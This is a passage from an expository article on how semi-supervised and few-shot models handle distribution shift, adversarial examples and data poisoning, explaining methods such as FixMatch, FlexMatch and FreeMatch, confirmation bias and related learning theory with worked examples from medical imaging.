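# Robustness of models trained with few labels: semi-supervised and few-shot methods and how they fail

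## What does it mean for a model trained on few labels to be robust?

Most machine-learning models learn from labeled data, which are examples paired with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "frog" or an X-ray with a diagnosis. The inputs are usually easy to collect, but the labels are often hard to get because each may require an hour of a specialist's time or a laboratory test. Two families of methods are designed to work with few labels. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Few-shot learning teaches a model a new task from a handful of labeled examples per class, using knowledge from earlier training. A model is robust if it keeps working when the data changes, when somebody deliberately alters its inputs, or when somebody has tampered with its training data.

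Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a team of radiologists who want software that detects prostate cancer in MRI scans. The team has some scans with confirmed diagnoses from an earlier study, but too few to train a modern neural network, and many unlabeled routine scans. Suppose there are 100 labeled scans and 100,000 unlabeled ones. Having only 100 labeled scans is realistic, since *SPARSE Data, Rich Results* (2025) puts the "low-data regime" in medical imaging at dozens to a few hundred labeled images.

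Suppose the team trains a model on both sets, gets good accuracy on scans it had set aside, and sends the software to other hospitals. The model can still fail there. The earlier study admitted only certain patients, the new hospitals serve different populations, and the cancer may be rarer there. Someone with a financial interest in a diagnosis could alter a scan, and someone could also have slipped altered scans into the 100,000 that no one looked through.

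### The two ways of learning from few labels

The semi-supervised team has labeled pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where $x$ is a scan and $y$ its diagnosis, and unlabeled scans $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_m$, with $m$ much larger than $n$. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual setup, in which both sets come from the same population. The radiologists' data already violate this condition, because study patients and routine patients come from different populations. Methods differ in how they use the unlabeled scans. Some use a model to predict labels for them (pseudo-labels), and others train the model to give the same output for altered versions of one scan (consistency training).

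Few-shot learning starts with a large labeled dataset covering a set of base classes. The new task has different classes, called novel classes, with a few labeled examples of each. These examples form the support set, and the new inputs the model must classify are called queries.

A "5-way 1-shot" task has five novel classes and one labeled image of each, so the support set is five images. Random guessing scores 20%. Some papers write "N-way K-shot" and others "K-way N-shot", but "way" always refers to the number of classes and "shot" to the number of examples per class. *Enhancing Prototypical Few-Shot Learning by Leveraging the Local-Level Strategy* (2021) follows a common protocol in which each task also has 15 queries per class, 75 in all, and the reported score is an average over many such tasks with different classes. Training often uses tasks of the same form. *Prototypical Networks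 for Few-shot Learning* (2017) repeatedly picks a few base classes at random, treats some of their examples as a support set and uses others as queries.

### When the data changes

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ describes how often each combination of input $x$ and label $y$ occurs. It factors as $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and the common types of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

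Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. This can happen when a model is trained mostly on data from older patients and then used on younger ones. Many researchers also use the term for a change of scanner, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) does, but Castro and colleagues treat that separately as "acquisition shift". The distinction has some value because a weaker scanner may lose the detail on which a diagnosis depended, which changes $P(y\mid x)$ too.

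Under *label shift*, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks as it did before. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By Bayes' rule, an X-ray that has a 50% probability of showing pneumonia at Mount Sinai has only about a 2% probability at the NIH, assuming that X-rays with pneumonia look the same in both places and so do X-rays without it. If the new proportions are known, a team can correct for this by weighting each training example with label $y$ by $p_{\text{new}}(y)/p_{\text{old}}(y)$.

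*Unseen classes* are classes that occur among the unlabeled examples but not the labeled ones. For example, some of the 100,000 routine scans will show an inflamed prostate or a bladder tumor. If each of the 100 labels is either "prostate cancer" or "healthy", a method that assigns one of these two labels to every scan will mislabel those scans.

A shift can occur between the labeled and unlabeled data, where it harms training, or between all the training data and the hospital where the model is used. The second kind alone can be severe. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

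### When somebody attacks

Distribution shift needs no ill will. An adversarial example does: it is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model misclassifies it. To measure the danger, Carmon and colleagues set two error rates side by side. The standard error of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong:

$$\text{err}_{\text{standard}}(f) = P\big(f(x) \neq y\big)$$

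The robust error is the probability that *some* permitted alteration $x'$ of the example makes it go wrong:

$$\text{err}_{\text{robust}}(f) = P\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x') \neq y\big)$$

$\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the image, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Leaving the image unchanged is allowed, so the robust error can never be lower than the standard error.

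The usual limit on an attacker's changes to small photographs is $\epsilon = 8/255$. A digital color image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255, which are typically rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before a network takes them. An attacker may therefore move each number up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, which people barely notice. The limit applies to each number separately, so in an image of 32 by 32 pixels the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once, each in whichever direction does the most harm.

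A model trained with few labels can be accurate on unaltered images and still fail completely under attack, so the first accuracy can't be used to predict the second. Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with pseudo-labels on half a million extra images, and it scored 96.4% on unaltered photographs and 0% under attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) reports the same failure in three well-known few-shot methods, which classified between 70% and 78% of unaltered images correctly in a 5-shot test and none of the attacked ones.

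Nobody can try every permitted $x'$, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack can lower this figure. One model in Carmon and colleagues' comparison had 57.4% robust accuracy, but an attack with a thousand restarts, run on a tenth of the test images, lowered it to 52.9%. Certified accuracy instead counts the inputs for which a proof shows that no alteration within the limit causes an error.

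In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training data to change what the model learns. Security researchers distinguish this from "evasion", which targets the inputs to a finished model. One possible result of poisoning is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. Having few labels can make poisoning easier. A team collects unlabeled data in bulk because it has no time to inspect it, and in a 1-shot task, an attacker who swaps a single image replaces the model's only example of a class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the official vocabulary of NIST, the American standards agency. According to the OECD, this vocabulary covers evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy for predictive models.

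### Why few labels make all this harder

Suppose a model is trained on ten labeled scans, five with cancer and five without. All five cancer scans come from Hospital A, whose scanner leaves a bright border on the image, and all five healthy scans come from Hospital B, whose scanner doesn't. The rules "cancer if there is a lesion" and "cancer if there is a bright border" both fit the labels perfectly, and more scans collected the same way would not distinguish the two rules. Later, both hospitals send scans of sick and healthy patients in equal numbers. The lesion rule still works, but the border rule is right only half the time. The border is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicted the label in the training data but does not predict it in general.

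When there are few labels, an unreliable feature can agree with all of them. Suppose the border agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of all scans. The probability that ten random labeled scans contain no exception is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A hundred scans will contain twenty exceptions on average, and the probability that they contain none is $0.8^{100}$, or roughly 2 in 10 billion. A yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with cancer will match ten labels by luck once in 1,024 times, so about ten out of 10,000 such features should match all ten labels, and none should match a hundred.

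More labels help only if they include exceptions. If every scan from Hospital A shows cancer, a model can label a thousand of them correctly by recognizing either the cancer or the hospital. Zech and colleagues had 158,323 X-rays and still ran into this problem when training networks to detect pneumonia. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data. A network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 there and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The team then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. A network trained with a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates did better than one trained with equal rates on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but the gain did not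 carry over to Indiana.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In the first, a spurious feature improves the test score. For example, surgeons draw ink marks around suspicious moles, so a skin-cancer classifier that uses the ink will outperform one that doesn't, but it loses that advantage on moles no doctor has marked yet. In the second, several rules score equally well and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, which they call underspecification. Such ties are much more common when there are few labels.

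When several rules fit the labels equally well, something else, such as the network's design, has to determine which one the model learns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy dataset in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all distinguish the two, since the moons are smaller. A simple network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

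With few labels, the tie-breaker is often the assumption that similar inputs probably share a label, so the boundary between classes should run through a region with few unlabeled examples. This may be right for the radiologists. But if the 100,000 scans form two clusters by hospital rather than by disease, the emptiest region lies between the two hospitals' scans, and the unlabeled data will strengthen the border rule.

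In few-shot learning, the earlier tasks determine which features the model uses. If the base classes all differed in color, the model will have learned to use color, which is little help in distinguishing two new classes that differ only in shape.

Pretraining on broad data can also determine which of two competing features a model relies on, as shown by models pretrained on huge collections of unlabeled tissue images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, note that such models greatly reduce the number of labels a new task needs. They also tested 20 of these models on images of lymph nodes. From the models' internal features, they could predict whether the tissue was cancerous with 93% to 99% accuracy, and which hospital it came from with 91% to 100%. The models had learned both features, so what matters is which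 one dominates. In 7 of the 20 models, a typical image's features were closer to those of different tissue from the same hospital than to those of the same tissue from another hospital. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, had earlier found robustness deficits in all 20 models they examined. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute behind that work, reports that one classifier confidently classified a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had linked with healthy tissue.

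Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, in effect ran the two-hospital example on real slides. They kept the number of training slides fixed and gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis, from none to the strongest possible, while the test slides had no such link. Each dataset had only 204 to 626 slides. As the link grew stronger, accuracy fell for most of the six pretrained models, though two that had learned from images together with text lost little accuracy on breast cancer. A standard statistical correction for hospital differences made the overall score worse in 34 of 48 combinations. The correction may remove useful information along with those differences.

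Language models also tend to favor one feature when the examples in a prompt fit more than one. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models prompts with examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models were strongly biased toward using a text's sentiment rather than its punctuation. Users usually want this, but when they wanted the other feature, the bias was often hard to overcome with instructions.

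### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments on these questions use a few public image collections. Researchers train a model on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then test it on variants of ImageNet, which contain altered or unusual images.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks |
| CIFAR-100 | The same number and size of photographs, in 100 classes |
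| CIFAR-FS | CIFAR-100 rearranged for few-shot learning, with separate classes for training and testing |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers: about 73,000 training images and 531,000 extra ones |
| ImageNet | About 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small images each, a standard few-shot test |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test photographs with added noise, blur and other damage |
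| ImageNetV2 | New test photographs, gathered by closely following the original procedure |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a standard network got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions and rooms, and from unusual angles |

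## How do semi-supervised methods use unlabeled data, and what must be true for them to work?

The radiologists' 100,000 unlabeled scans show only which kinds of scan are common and which resemble each other. To use them to improve a cancer detector, a method has to assume that the distribution of scans is related to which ones show cancer. Most current methods use pseudo-labeling, consistency training or both, and the assumption is easiest to see in what these techniques compute.

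### Pseudo-labeling and consistency training

Pseudo-labeling, which treats a model's predictions as if they were real labels, goes back to the 1960s. Most versions use only confident predictions. Let $q$ be the probabilities that the model gives the classes for one unlabeled image, and $\hat{q}$ the class with the highest probability. The image then adds

$$\mathbb{1}\big(\max(q) \ge \tau\big)\, H(\hat{q}, q)$$

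to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The first factor is 1 if the highest probability reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single target class is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that class. Training therefore makes the model surer of what it already predicted.

Consistency training can do without a predicted class. In the Π-Model ("pi model"), an early version, the network processes two randomly altered copies of an unlabeled image $u$, and the loss includes the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities:

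$$\big\|\,p(y \mid \alpha_1(u)) - p(y \mid \alpha_2(u))\,\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are small random alterations, such as shifting the picture by a few pixels. A network that made the same prediction for every image would make this term zero, so it still needs the labeled examples to learn to distinguish the classes.

The Π-Model compares two noisy predictions. Mean Teacher, which *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) introduced, takes one of them from a steadier "teacher" network. The teacher has the same design as the "student" network being trained, and its weights are a running average of the student's. The student trains to match the teacher. The teacher changes after every training step, whereas an earlier method averaged old predictions and could update them only once per pass through the data (*A Review on Semi-Supervised Relation Extraction*, 2021). Virtual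 adversarial training replaces the random alteration with the small change that moves the prediction furthest. This search is much like the one attackers use to find adversarial examples, but it needs no label because it compares the new prediction with the old one.

On their own, these techniques do poorly with very few labels. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) re-ran several of them with the same network and training procedure. With 250 labeled CIFAR-10 photographs (25 per class), the Π-Model misclassified 54% of test images, pseudo-labeling 50% and Mean Teacher 32%. The FixMatch method, which combines pseudo-labeling with consistency training, misclassified 5%.

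### One image's way through FixMatch

Each FixMatch training step uses $B$ labeled images $x_b$ with labels $p_b$, and $\mu B$ unlabeled images $u_b$. The loss is $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, where

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big)$$

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\, H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

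Here $p_m(y \mid x)$ is the model's class probabilities for an image $x$, $\alpha$ is a weak alteration and $\mathcal{A}$ is a strong one. The first term, $\ell_s$, is the ordinary supervised loss. In the second, $q_b = p_m(y \mid \alpha(u_b))$ is the prediction for the weakly altered image, and $\hat{q}_b$ is the resulting pseudo-label. The weight $\lambda_u$ sets how much the unlabeled images count. Sohn and colleagues used $B = 64$, $\mu = 7$, $\tau = 0.95$ and $\lambda_u = 1$ on every dataset except ImageNet, so each step used 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images.

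Suppose one of the 448 unlabeled images is a photograph of a frog. The weak alteration flips it left to right half the time and shifts it by up to 12.5%, which is four pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. If the model then gives "frog" a probability of 97%, which is above the 95% threshold, "frog" becomes the pseudo-label. At 90%, the photograph would not contribute to training in this step, though it could in a later one.

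The strong alteration then heavily distorts the original photograph with random changes, such as to color, contrast and angle, and blanks out a square patch. The model gives this version only a 40% probability of being a frog, so the loss for the photograph is $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. At 90%, the loss would be 0.11.

$\ell_u$ averages over all 448 images, including those below the threshold. Early in training few images pass, so the unlabeled term is small, and it grows as the model becomes more confident. Earlier methods got this effect by raising $\lambda_u$ on a schedule.

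The method needs both weak and strong alterations. When Sohn and colleagues used strong alterations to produce the pseudo-labels too, training diverged early. When they used weak alterations for both the pseudo-labels and the predictions trained to match them, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to the 10% of random guessing. The weakly altered image has to supply the pseudo-label for the strongly altered one, and the model learns from the difference between the two.

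FixMatch is also sensitive to which images are labeled. With one labeled image per class, chosen at random, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% over 16 training runs. Sohn and colleagues then chose the ten images by how typical they were of their classes. The most typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, and the outliers gave 10%. A team that labels ten images cannot easily tell how typical they are, because the ranking came from models trained on all the labels.

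### Where to set the threshold

A high threshold keeps out wrong pseudo-labels, but it also wastes data and can give some classes more pseudo-labels than others. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) derive this in *FreeMatch* for two equally common classes whose examples form bell curves on a line. If the curves are centered at −2 and 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the model's confidence in the second class at point $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, then only points below −2.94 or above 2.94 reach 95% confidence. By their formula, 16% of the data get a pseudo-label for the wide class, 9% get one for the narrow class, and 75% go unused. Training on those pseudo-labels would teach the model that the wide class is nearly twice as common as the narrow one.

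Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, give each class its own threshold. They count how many unlabeled images have passed the fixed threshold for each class $c$, and lower the bar for classes with few:

$$\mathcal{T}(c) = \frac{\sigma(c)}{\max_{c'} \sigma(c')}\,\tau$$

where $\sigma(c)$ is the count. If 4,000 images have passed as trucks and 2,000 as cats, the threshold for cats falls from 0.95 to 0.475. (The final version bends this scale so that it falls further, to about 0.32.) On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, FlexMatch cut the error from 46.4% to 39.9%. On the house numbers of SVHN, it raised the error from 3.8% to 8.2% with 40 labels, and from 2.0% to 6.7% with 1,000. A likely reason is that a low count can mean either that a class is hard or that it is rare. Digits on houses are not equally common, and FlexMatch will keep lowering the threshold for a rare digit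 however well the model recognizes it.

FreeMatch replaces the fixed confidence threshold with one that starts at one divided by the number of classes (10% for CIFAR-10) and then follows the model's average confidence on unlabeled images. It lowers this threshold for classes the model predicts less often. FreeMatch also adds a loss term that encourages varied predictions. According to *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), this term prevents the model from predicting only a few classes early in training. With one label per class on CIFAR-10, FreeMatch's error was 5.78 percentage points lower than FlexMatch's.

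*SoftMatch* (2023) replaces the cutoff with a weight, so training uses every pseudo-label but gives less weight to those with below-average confidence. Even at the start, when the model is unsure about most images, the average weight is at least half the maximum. Training therefore includes more wrong labels, but the additional ones have reduced weight.

### Confirmation bias

All of these rules select by confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose it gives the frog photograph a 97% probability of being a cat. The photograph passes the threshold, and the model trains on distorted versions of it with the label "cat". The model then becomes more confident in the mistake, starts to label similar frogs as cats, and trains on those labels too. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

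In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured confirmation bias using a simple method that trains a network on its own predictions for all unlabeled images, with no confidence threshold. The method misclassified 11.4% of validation images when given 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, and 52.4% when given 500. In a separate test with stronger augmentation, a network trained on 500 labeled images alone had an error of 43.6%, so the simple method may well have been worse than ignoring the unlabeled images. With the simple method, the network also became much more confident in its wrong predictions during training.

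Two changes fixed most of this. The first is mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions, such as 70% frog and 30% truck. This discourages extreme confidence. The second is to put at least 16 labeled images into every batch of 100. Without that rule, 500 labels amount to about one real label per batch, which has too little influence against the pseudo-labels. Mixup alone cut the error to 32.1%, the batch rule alone to 35.1%, and the two together to 13.7%. On a different network, the two changes together still left an error of 29.5% until Arazo and colleagues added more random distortions and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

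*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) checked how many of FlexMatch's pseudo-labels were correct at the end of training and found that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels. Adding pseudo-labels from a clustering of the images helped, and it helped more the earlier in training they were added, because most wrong pseudo-labels arise early.

### The assumptions, and a case where they fail

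The tie-breaker described earlier combines two assumptions. The smoothness assumption is that similar inputs share a label, and the cluster assumption is that the boundary between classes runs through the sparse space between clusters. Many methods also rely on the manifold assumption, which is that the data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that distance should be measured along that surface.

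A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Nearly all possible combinations of those numbers produce images that look like static, and only a tiny fraction produce photographs. Shifting a photograph of a frog by one pixel may change most of the numbers, but the result is still a photograph of a frog.

*Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori, 2026) connects the methods to the assumptions. Consistency training smooths the classifier along the surface the data lie on. Self-training pushes the boundary into sparse regions, because it penalizes low-confidence predictions and confidence is lowest near the boundary. FixMatch does both. It also requires alterations that don't change the label, and choosing them takes knowledge of the task. Sohn and colleagues flipped images left to right on every dataset except SVHN, where a mirrored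 digit may no longer be a digit. In the radiologists' images, blanking out a square could remove the tumor.

A small example shows what happens when the cluster assumption is false. Let each input be a single number, spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Inputs below 0.5 belong to class A, and those above 0.5 belong to class B. A method that relies on the cluster assumption puts the boundary in the gap between the intervals, say at 1.5. It then misclassifies every input between 0.5 and 1, which is a quarter of the inputs, so the error is 25%. More unlabeled points would locate the gap more precisely, but the error would stay at 25%.

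A supervised method could solve this problem with labels alone by putting the boundary midway between the two nearest labeled examples from different classes. With $n$ random labels, its average error is about $1/(2n)$, or 2.5% with 20 labels and 0.5% with 100. Real semi-supervised methods also try to fit their labels, so a labeled B at 0.8 would pull the boundary out of the gap. With only four labels, though, there is a 32% chance ($0.75^4$) that none lies between 0.5 and 1, and then nothing in the training data shows that the gap is the wrong place for the boundary. The two intervals could represent the two hospitals in the earlier example, with the disease boundary running through one hospital's patients.

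### When unlabeled data provably helps

In the interval example, the unlabeled data were plentiful and accurately described the inputs, but they didn't show where the label changes. Ben-David, Lu and Pál argued in 2008 that this problem is general. They considered how many labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, in the worst case over all labelings that rules in a chosen family could produce. They conjectured that perfect knowledge of the input distribution reduces this number by at most a constant factor, which depends on the family but not on the distribution. They proved this for the simplest families on a line, including single boundary points like the one at 0.5. Mey and Loog survey later work in *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019).

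In that case, unlimited unlabeled data would show that half of all inputs lie to the left of the gap, but not what share lies to the left of the boundary if the boundary could be anywhere. Finding that share takes labels, and the number needed grows in the same way with or without the unlabeled data.

Later work settled much of the question. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi proved a slightly weaker version of the conjecture when labels contain no noise and the family of rules has limited flexibility, and showed that the conjecture fails for families with unlimited flexibility. Even an improvement of at most a constant factor can be useful. Needing a tenth as many labels would save a lot of money for a team that pays a specialist for each one, and Mey and Loog point out that the constant can be as large as one likes for a flexible enough family.

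When labels are noisy, unlabeled data can still fail to improve the learning rate, as Göpfert and colleagues showed in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019). Suppose two problems have the same input distribution, but in some region labels lean slightly toward A in one and slightly toward B in the other. Only labels can distinguish the two problems, and $\ell$ labels cannot detect a lean much smaller than $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. If the possible labelings include such pairs, the worst-case excess error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, even for a learner that knows the input distribution exactly.

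The error can shrink at a faster rate only if the labels are related to how the inputs are distributed. Göpfert and colleagues construct an example with two kinds of input, where the probability of a positive label equals the share of inputs of that kind. If 60% of inputs are of the first kind, then 60% of those are positive, and 40% of the second kind are. The best rule labels the more common kind positive, so a learner can find it by counting unlabeled inputs. With $\ell^2$ unlabeled examples, the excess error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\ell$, compared with $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ from $\ell$ labels alone. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, and it makes labels unnecessary. They also construct a problem where labels remain necessary and unlabeled data still improve the rate from $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ to $1/\ell$. In a related result, *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) proves that, for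 distributions described by a few continuous parameters, unlabeled data improve the rate as much as labeled data do under certain conditions.

*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) summarizes what is known about when unlabeled data help. Without assumptions, they do not improve worst-case error rates, but they can bring drastic gains for particular input distributions, or when the labeling rule and the distribution are "compatible", as the cluster assumption requires. Dughmi and Pour add that a learner may achieve such a gain without being able to confirm it.

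Suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs, and each allowed rule gives a single label to at least 9,900 of them. If all inputs are equally common, a learner can predict the label of one labeled example everywhere and have an expected error of at most about 2%. But if the real data fall mostly on the 100 exceptions, this method can fail badly. Checking that the inputs are evenly spread takes on the order of 100 unlabeled examples. Unlabeled data can eventually settle this question because it concerns only the inputs, but they can't establish whether the class boundary follows the clusters, since that depends on the labels.

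Semi-supervised methods also can't guarantee that using unlabeled data will do no harm. According to Mey and Loog, Krijthe and Loog proved that for a broad group of classifiers, there is always some labeling of the unlabeled examples that would make the semi-supervised model worse than the supervised one. That labeling may be unrealistic in practice, but ruling it out requires another assumption.

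### Cause and effect

Schölkopf and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the direction of cause and effect can indicate whether such an assumption is reasonable. Their principle is that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from age and smoking, which are causes. Unlabeled data show how many people smoke, which has no bearing on how dangerous smoking is. Predicting a disease from its symptoms is an "anticausal" problem, because the label causes the input. The distribution of symptoms then combines those of sick and healthy people, and it may form visible groups.

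By this argument, unlabeled scans should help the radiologists, since a tumor causes the appearance of a scan. But the scanner also affects that appearance, so the scans may still group most clearly by hospital. Unlabeled data can help even when the inputs cause the labels. Mey and Loog note that even if the distribution of inputs carries no information about the labels, it shows which inputs are common, and a learner with limited flexibility can use that to prioritize accuracy on those inputs.

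### When self-training corrects its own errors

FixMatch ends up far more accurate than its early predictions, although confirmation bias would suggest that a model trained on its own mistakes can only get worse. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove that such improvement should happen under certain conditions. They call two images neighbors if an altered version of one can match, or nearly match, an altered version of the other. *Expansion* means that any small group of images within a class has a neighborhood at least $c$ times as large as the group. *Separation* means that the share of images that alterations can carry into another class, $s$, is very small.

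Consider all the frogs with wrong pseudo-labels. By expansion, the correctly labeled frogs in their neighborhood are at least $c-1$ times as numerous. A model that has to treat neighbors alike cannot fit both groups, and it contradicts fewer pseudo-labels by siding with the correct ones. If $G_{\text{pl}}$ is the model that produced the pseudo-labels and $\hat{G}$ the one that best balances fitting them against consistency, then

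$$\text{Err}(\hat{G}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,s$$

The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong and that $c$ is greater than 3. If 10% are wrong in every class, with $c = 6$ and $s = 0.1\%$, the new model's error is at most 4.24%. As $c$ falls toward 3, the first fraction approaches 1 and the guaranteed improvement disappears. The theorem may also explain why strong alterations help. They enlarge the neighborhoods and so raise $c$, as long as an altered frog is still recognizable as a frog.

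The interval example violates expansion because class B consists of two pieces, from 0.5 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and no small alteration leads from one to the other. If the first pseudo-labels put the boundary in the gap between them, they mislabel every point in the first piece. The correctly labeled B's are then all across the gap, and the only correct labels nearby belong to class A.

Expansion is hard to check for real images. Images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbors, so the condition applies to the whole population they come from, and the argument relies on the network generalizing to the images in between. Wei and colleagues searched the outputs of an image generator and found correctly classified images close to misclassified ones, which supports expansion for generated images. The theorem also assumes that predictions stay consistent under the worst permitted alteration,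 whereas FixMatch samples alterations at random.

### Using unlabeled data without the cluster assumption

Some methods avoid these assumptions by using unlabeled data only to estimate error rates more precisely. Suppose the radiologists know that 10% of routine scans show cancer. Their model flags 15% of the unlabeled scans and 80% of the labeled cancer scans. Flagged cancers should then make up 8% of all routine scans ($0.10 \times 0.80$), so the other 7% that the model flags must be false alarms. The team has estimated its false-alarm rate without labeling any healthy scans or assuming anything about clusters. Estimates like this can also be used to train a model.

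Hirose and colleagues extend the approach from two classes to many and find the combination of labeled and unlabeled estimates with the smallest random error. In their tests, it matched or outperformed existing semi-supervised methods. The approach depends on knowing how common each class is. For example, if only 5% of routine scans show cancer, flagged cancers make up 4% of the total and the same figures imply 11% false alarms. The calculation also requires the labeled cancer scans to resemble the unlabeled scans that show cancer, which may not be true for the radiologists' study patients.

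## When does unlabeled data make a model worse?

Suppose the radiologists will use their detector only on patients like those in the original study. Their 100 labeled scans then represent those patients well. But the 100,000 routine scans may show other diseases, come from other scanners and contain cancer at a different rate. The team could train on the labeled scans alone, so a semi-supervised method is worth using only if it does better than that.

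### How the early tests hid the problem

For years, researchers tested semi-supervised methods by taking a fully labeled dataset such as CIFAR-10 and deleting all but a few thousand labels, so every unlabeled image belonged to one of the labeled classes. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* that this is very different from practice. For example, a team that wants to recognize ten people from a few photographs of each might add a large collection of strangers' faces, almost none of which would show any of the ten.

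Oliver and colleagues reimplemented the main semi-supervised methods of the time using the same network for each. They tuned each method's training settings over 1,000 trials and did the same for a baseline trained only on the labeled images. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, the baseline misclassified 20.3% of test images and the Π-Model 16.4%. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-Model cut the error from 34.9% to 12.4%, so a good part of that apparent gain came from a weak baseline. The best semi-supervised method in the new comparison had an error of 13.1%. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the 4,000 labeled images reached 12.1% without any unlabeled CIFAR-10 images.

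"Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms" criticizes the large validation sets, the labeled images that researchers set aside for choosing settings. Many papers trained on 1,000 labeled SVHN digits but chose their settings with about 7,000 others, which a real team would have used for training. If a team can spare only 100 labeled images for validation and its model is 80% accurate, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with half a point for 7,000 images. A team with few labels may therefore be unable to tell whether unlabeled data made its model better or worse.

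Oliver and colleagues found that performance could "degrade drastically" when the classes in the unlabeled data differed from those in the labeled data. Later researchers examined how far it falls and why.

### Three kinds of mismatch

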